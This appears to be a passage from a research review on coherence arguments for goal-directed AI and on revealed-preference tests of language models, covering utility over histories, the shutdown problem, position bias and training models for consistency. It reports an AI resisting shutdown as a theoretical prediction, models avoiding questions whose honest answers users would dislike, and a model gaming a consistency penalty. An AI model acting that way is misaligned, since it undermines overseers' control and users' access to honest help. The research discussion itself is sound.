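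An agent with cyclic preferences might also have a reason not to remove the cycle from its successors. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. To make a successor consistent, it would have to reverse one of these preferences, perhaps the one for water over tea. The successor would then pay to swap water for tea, and the original agent would see this as paying for a worse drink.

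Bales therefore expects pressure towards maximising expected utility but not full conformity, with the most pressure where exploitation is most likely. Choice data can test this weaker claim, which predicts that agents will choose more consistently from the kinds of menus they often face than from unfamiliar ones.

Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he argues that a very capable machine might still look coherent to people, because its inconsistencies would be too subtle for them to find. If testers can't work out which menus would expose those inconsistencies, their tests have little statistical power, and a perfect score is weak evidence that the machine is coherent.

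### Utility over histories

Suppose both premises are true. The conclusion might still predict nothing, because an observer can always find a utility function that fits. Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning people's biases, makes this objection with a simple construction. Take any policy, and let $h$ be any history of the agent's actions and observations. Then give action $a$ the utility

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

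The agent's actual policy scores 1 at every step, and any departure from it scores less. So even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function over histories, for the same reason that utility over dated fruit fitted every record. If the coherence argument's conclusion is true of a twitching robot, it doesn't imply that capable agents will pursue goals, gather resources or resist interference.

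Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he bases this on what people want and how they train AI. He does not claim that advanced AI will be harmless. One reply to him is that training removes preferences for pointless histories, because it rewards results and penalises agents that go round in circles. This reply may well be correct, but it depends on facts about training, which are not part of the coherence argument and are less simple than they look. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but that trained agents often don't adopt this reward as their goal.

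Grace (2021) replies differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its internal preferences and beliefs, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 a week by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. We could say that the assistant likes exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

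Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. She thinks agents with conflicting preferences will likewise tend to change, usually by settling on something close to what they already wanted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a peculiar sequence of trades. The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, its designers or its competitors. Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and observes that humans have kept making the choices in the Allais paradox.

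Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that nobody has adequately defined these inner preferences. Grace suggests that one might be a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares expected utility to the health points that video game characters lose when they are hurt. A doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would learn nothing about how livers work, even though someone could prove theorems about health points and real people do die if they suffer enough damage.

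Inner preferences have a clear meaning in simple systems such as the calculating drinks program. Ngo's objection is strongest for systems that are less well understood. The objection also limits what choice data can contribute, because Grace's argument is about the mechanism behind the choices. Shah largely agrees with Grace that an agent with weak or conflicting goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, but he doubts the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all.

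### Limiting what utility can depend on

Wentworth and Lorell answer the objection that utility maximisation is an empty claim by restricting the utility function. They consider an agent that moves deterministically between states over several steps and whose utility depends only on the final state.

Suppose a robot can be in the left room or the right room, and at each step it can stay or cross to the other. Its policy is always to stay. If it starts on the left, it could have ended on the right, so staying is optimal only if the left room is worth at least as much as the right:

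$$V(\text{left})\ge V(\text{right}).$$

If it starts on the right, the same reasoning gives

$$V(\text{right})\ge V(\text{left}).$$

The two rooms must therefore have equal value, so every other policy is optimal too. But if utility can depend on the robot's path, we can subtract 1 from its utility for every crossing. Staying is then the only optimal policy, just as a penalty for moving explained why the office worker stayed at either desk.

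The general theorem applies this reasoning at every step. Wentworth and Lorell work backwards, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. If a policy sometimes goes to state X and sometimes to state Y when it could have reached either, an optimal agent must value X and Y equally at that moment, and so must also value the final states it reaches from them equally. If these ties link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise the tied states form separate groups, and the policy's choices between groups contain no cycles. We can then number the groups in order of preference, which gives a utility function that isn't constant.

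This restriction plays a different role from local non-satiation. The theorem allows ties, so one reversal need not refute utility maximisation. Suppose there is also a hallway, and the robot always leaves it for the left room but stays put if it starts in either room. A utility of 1 for each room and 0 for the hallway fits this policy, so the reversal between the rooms shows only that they are tied. In Afriat's theorem, by contrast, two purchases can refute utility maximisation, because local non-satiation implies that the consumer strictly prefers the chosen bundle to any that was cheaper at the time.

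To refute the robot's consistency as easily, we would need a similar assumption. Suppose the robot gets a coin if it crosses, and its coins count as part of the final state, but it still stays put in both rooms. A utility function that decreases with coins fits this behaviour. If we assume that the robot likes coins, no function of the final state fits, because the left room without a coin would have to be at least as good as the right room with one, and the right room without a coin at least as good as the left room with one. Limiting utility to final states rules out rewards for the route, and assuming that the robot likes coins rules out explanations based on indifference or a dislike of money. Economists who use Afriat's theorem make both kinds of assumption. Their utility functions depend on the goods in the bundle, not on the date or the shopper's earlier purchases.

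Wentworth and Lorell see the restriction as the point of the theorem. They take coherence to be about whether an agent maximises utility over some particular kind of thing, and think it has most content when the agent acts now to influence something far in the future. This answers Shah's objection for agents that care about distant outcomes, but we still need evidence that a given agent is one of them. The theorem doesn't support the first premise either. A robot with a gap between the two rooms could stay put every time and lose nothing, even though no utility function that ranks one room above the other fits its policy. And because the theorem excludes chance, it can't distinguish expected utility from other ways of ranking gambles.

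The choice of what utility can depend on also affects whether capable agents would resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave its off switch alone, press it, or stop people from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, under Thornley's assumptions it will reliably stop people from pressing the switch. Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences so that they lack such a preference.

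The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with its switch, not about the interference itself. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the problem reject this assumption. An agent that strongly dislikes interfering with its switch could prefer to stay on and still leave the switch alone. Its utility would depend partly on its own actions, as the twitching robot's does, but here the dependence would serve a purpose and allow a definite prediction.

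Thorstad also argues that even if an AI system maximises utility, we need to know what it values before we can predict that it will resist shutdown. Staying on helps with many goals, but the system might also value human welfare or respect for people's wishes, and these could outweigh self-preservation. Thorstad warns that the technical remedies researchers have proposed for the shutdown problem greatly reduce a system's performance, so it matters whether the threat is real. Choice data could help if testers offered a system ways to protect itself that conflict to different degrees with its instructions.

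## Language models tested as choosers

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can give a model thousands of menus at little cost and change a single word between them, so they can collect longer and cleaner records than any shopper provides. These records are also evidence about the coherence argument, whose second premise suggests that more capable models should choose more consistently.

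### Budgets and axioms

In a 2023 study, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in four settings: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to *Revealed Rationality*, the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting and it outperformed people in comparable experiments, though such simple tasks gave few opportunities for inconsistent choices.

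Later tests produced more mixed results. Wen (2025) assigned models personas such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert", which substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. Seror (2024) applied GARP to moral choices and found that models differed. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though models that wrote out more reasoning before answering did substantially better. They also found ambiguity aversion when the odds were unknown. *Revealed Rationality*, which describes all three studies, found no test of Echenique and Saito's axiom on language models as of August 2026.

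These results resemble those for people, who also do worse on tests of expected utility than on GARP. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much harder the stricter axioms are to satisfy.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models gave stronger and more coherent answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later found that substantial incoherence remained. In both studies, the answers had no consequences for the models.

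In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between two Quora-style questions and answered the one they picked. In another, they chose between two work tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and started on one. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, without telling the models in advance. In a third, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words or writing metaphors.

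Wang and colleagues compare this design to paying people according to their choices. The comparison is imperfect. Experimenters know that people want money, but having to do the task it chooses gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does. Still, the design records what the model does as well as what it says it prefers.

The models usually preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they wrote when free to write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome, and the odds of choosing one were about a sixth of those for otherwise similar questions. Among tasks that needed the same amount of text, they were more likely to choose the shorter version if the task was tedious than if it was creative.

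Wang and colleagues call this last pattern tedium aversion, but a model that expected to make more mistakes in a long list of temperature conversions might choose the same way. The choices can be used to predict which tasks the models will pick, but not to establish why they pick them.

### Position bias

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. If the record of choices leaves out the order of the options, a reader can't tell whether position affected the choice.

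Wang and colleagues randomise the order and estimate the effect of position together with the preferences. They give each task a score $s$, and assume that when task $i$ comes first and task $j$ second, the model chooses the first with probability

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+\alpha)}}.$$

This is the softmax rule for two options, with an added advantage $\alpha$ for coming first. Suppose a model choosing between tea and coffee takes tea 90% of the time when tea comes first, and 50% of the time when it comes second. The odds of choosing tea are then 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The rule gives these odds if the model's preference alone makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of tea, and coming first multiplies an option's odds by three. Without the position effect, the model would choose tea 75% of the time.

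On the GDPval tasks, coming first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by an estimated 257 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. This effect was smaller on average for models that reason before answering.

The scores cannot reveal inconsistency, because numbers always form a ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore use the raw choices to count how many sets of three tasks form a cycle. Position bias still affects these counts. A model that always picks the first option will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea if the pairs are presented in that order. If the order within each pair is random, such a model will produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three.

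More capable models produced fewer cycles. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. It was −0.60 and still statistically significant when the six models with the strongest position bias were excluded. The same exclusion weakened the rank correlation to −0.43, which was not significant. On the GDPval tasks, excluding seven strongly biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

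Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is correct if the question is whether one ranking of the tasks fits the recorded choices. But the trend could appear because position has less effect on the choices of more capable models, even if their preferences among tasks are no more consistent. The results therefore give the second premise some support on the questions and little on the work tasks. The models also differ in many ways besides capability.

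### Reading the scores behind an answer

An observer usually has to estimate a chooser's probabilities from repeated choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) could read them directly for seven models whose internal workings are public. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities. When a prompt ends just before the model names option A or B, the gap between the two scores determines how much more likely the model is to name one than the other. For five closed models, Buchanan and Foster mostly relied on repeated choices.

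Within a single menu, the softmax rule makes these scores behave like utilities with random noise added, whatever the model has learned. Only comparisons between menus can therefore test for a stable preference.

The menus contained investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies). Each model had to answer with one token, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster checked whether the model named an option on the menu and whether its preference switched as one portfolio gradually improved. The table shows their other four tests, on which 1 is a perfect score.

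| Test | Requirement for a perfect score | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices between pairs of portfolios form no cycles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Identical options | If A and B are the same portfolio, each is equally likely | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Irrelevant option | Adding a portfolio worse than both A and B leaves their odds unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

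In the tests of dominance, transitivity and irrelevant options, the researchers corrected for each option's position in the list. When a menu had two options, they showed it in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any advantage of position. This is safer than estimating one position effect for each model, because they found that the effect varied from menu to menu.

Favouring the first of two identical portfolios doesn't violate utility maximisation, since a maximiser can break ties in any way. Position also mattered most when the options were close. Across the seven public models, it never decided the choice when one portfolio dominated the other. It decided 14% of choices between a portfolio with a higher return and one with a lower risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that the fitted utility function rated as equal. Researchers could test whether the 14% are really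 ties by adding a small bonus to the rejected portfolio, since a maximiser that was indifferent would then switch to it.

A model can also fail the test with an irrelevant option and still have a stable ranking. A score of 0.5 on one menu means that adding the extra portfolio tripled the odds of choosing A over B or cut them to a third, but the model's favourite may stay the same. Such a failure is evidence against the Luce rule, and therefore against using these probabilities to measure how strongly a model prefers one option.

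### Adding the model's beliefs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for their beliefs as well as their choices. They gave the models patient information in four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The model estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in a separate conversation it either diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or deferred the decision.

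The estimate matters because the same diagnosis can imply different preferences. Suppose a model assigns an illness a 20% probability and diagnoses it. If the model minimises expected cost, it must treat a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability it assigns is actually 10%, the ratio must be at least nine.

Yamin and colleagues used the softmax rule to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and compared them with the costs the model said it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

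| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The stated costs are a poor guide to behaviour, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because they were tested on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also nearly always deferred, which makes a high match easy to achieve, because a deferral cost of zero explains every deferral. Near-constant deferral gives little evidence of how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

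Yamin and colleagues then added the model's own probability estimate to the decision prompt. An agent that was already using this estimate would have learned nothing new, yet the models deferred less and their fitted costs changed substantially. With high reasoning, GPT-5's choices now matched its fitted costs in every case. The models may not have been using the estimates they gave, or seeing a number may have changed how they weighed the outcomes, and the choices are consistent with both explanations.

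Random errors in the probability estimates are unlikely to explain the results, because shifting the estimates by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. But this check would not detect a model that consistently reports one probability and acts on another. *Revealed Rationality* notes that an earlier paper by the same group found that models' stated probabilities did not fully account for their decisions.

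The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in a quarter with minimal reasoning. Even so, the original fitted costs helped predict how much the prompt would benefit a model. The expected benefit of adopting the requested costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the prompt's actual benefit.

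The same method failed for prompts that supplied the true probability of illness. If these prompts had changed only the models' beliefs, the predicted and actual benefits should have risen together, but their correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also let the costs change, although they estimated the new costs from the decisions they were trying to explain. The prompts were meant to correct the models' beliefs, but they had apparently changed the models' preferences as well.

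### Whose choices they are

A shopper remains the same person from one week to the next, even if their tastes change. It is less clear which of a language model's answers belong to the same chooser. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that it values a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2).$$

A higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive $\beta$, but for some the estimate depended heavily on the wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 0.0091 with the ordinary prompt and 0.00015 when the same information appeared in a compact format. The first estimate implies that the model prefers a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 40%, and the second implies the opposite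 preference.

These preferences conflict if the chooser is the model, but if the chooser is the model together with its prompt, there are two choosers, and each may be consistent. In Salant and Rubinstein's terms, each wording is a frame that triggers its own ranking. But if every difference in the prompt creates a new chooser, no answers to different prompts can contradict each other, just as labelling each fruit with its date made every sequence of choices consistent.

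*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that batch. Paraphrases count as the same question, so a model fails if rewording a question produces a contradiction. This sensible compromise allows a model to be cautious as a pension adviser and bold as a venture capitalist, but not to change its attitude to risk because the layout changed. Observers still have to decide which differences are part of the role, and they can't learn this from the choices.

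How broadly a model's choices must be consistent depends on the use. A hospital that always gives a model the same instructions needs consistency under those instructions, but someone who claims that the model itself values one outcome over another needs evidence that the preference survives a change of role. Wen found that personas changed how consistent the choices were, so the high scores of a model without a persona may not carry over to the roles in which people use it.

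Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, but this also meant that the model could not remember what it had turned down. An agent needs that memory to follow Thornley's rule for avoiding losses. A cycle across separate sessions therefore doesn't show that the model would lose money in a single session where it could see all its earlier trades.

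### Training a model to pass

*Revealed Rationality* also proposes using the axioms to train models. Most training needs someone to provide correct answers or say which responses are better. Consistency can be checked without this help, because it depends only on the model's own choices. A computer can generate budgets, collect the model's choices, and penalise the model by one minus the efficiency index.

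Some records violate GARP but still have an index of 1. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability one, provided the model spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on the current budget and prices.

A similar penalty applies to beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents on two one-dollar bets. The penalty is the largest sure loss per dollar staked, here 5 cents. A third penalty, based on Echenique and Saito's axiom, tests beliefs and preferences together.

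Andrews warns that consistency doesn't determine which objective a model pursues, so these penalties can only supplement other training. For example, Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have different attitudes to risk, with target values for $\beta$ of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On menus not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both versions scored at least 0.93 on five of the six tests. On the sixth, which included an irrelevant option, they scored 0.95 and 0.80. Yet the first would choose the riskier of the two portfolios above and the second would choose the safer one, so someone who saw only the test scores couldn't tell which version suited a cautious investor.

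The training had also penalised failures on the tests, including cycles, position bias and sensitivity to irrelevant options. When trained without most of these penalties, the two versions scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the test with an irrelevant option. The improvement shows that the penalties worked and that their effect carried over to new menus of the same kind. It is not evidence for the coherence argument, because the training rewarded consistency directly.

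Consistency is more informative when models were not trained for it. *Revealed Rationality* cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained models to forecast events and found that the models' probabilities became more consistent, although the training did not reward consistency. Forecasts all have to match the same world, so they should become more consistent as they become more accurate. Preferences have no such common target, and better performance at a task need not make them more consistent.

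A model can also avoid a penalty in an unhelpful way, for instance by spending its entire budget on bread whatever the user needs. Testers therefore need to check how the model behaves in settings its training didn't cover, and whether its choices serve the user.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) use consistent choices as training data. They train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers, to predict what people will buy. They create 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing purchases at random and keeping each one only if the shopper's record still satisfies GARP. They then give the trained model 35 choices by each of 154 real people in an experiment with three goods, and it predicts up to 15 more for each person.

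Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, but the training still reduced the average error by 31% for the next choice and by 17 to 18% over longer periods. It improved the forecasts for 121 people over ten choices. Assuming that people maximise utility can therefore be useful for predicting their choices, even when the assumption is false for most of them.

GARP may not fully explain the better forecasts, however. Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model with the original Chronos-2, but not with a version trained on shoppers who spend their budgets at random and need not satisfy GARP. Such a version might also have made better forecasts because, as Becker showed, even random shoppers buy less of a good when its price rises. And because the model learned to predict other people's purchases, its success is not evidence either way about whether it has preferences of its own.
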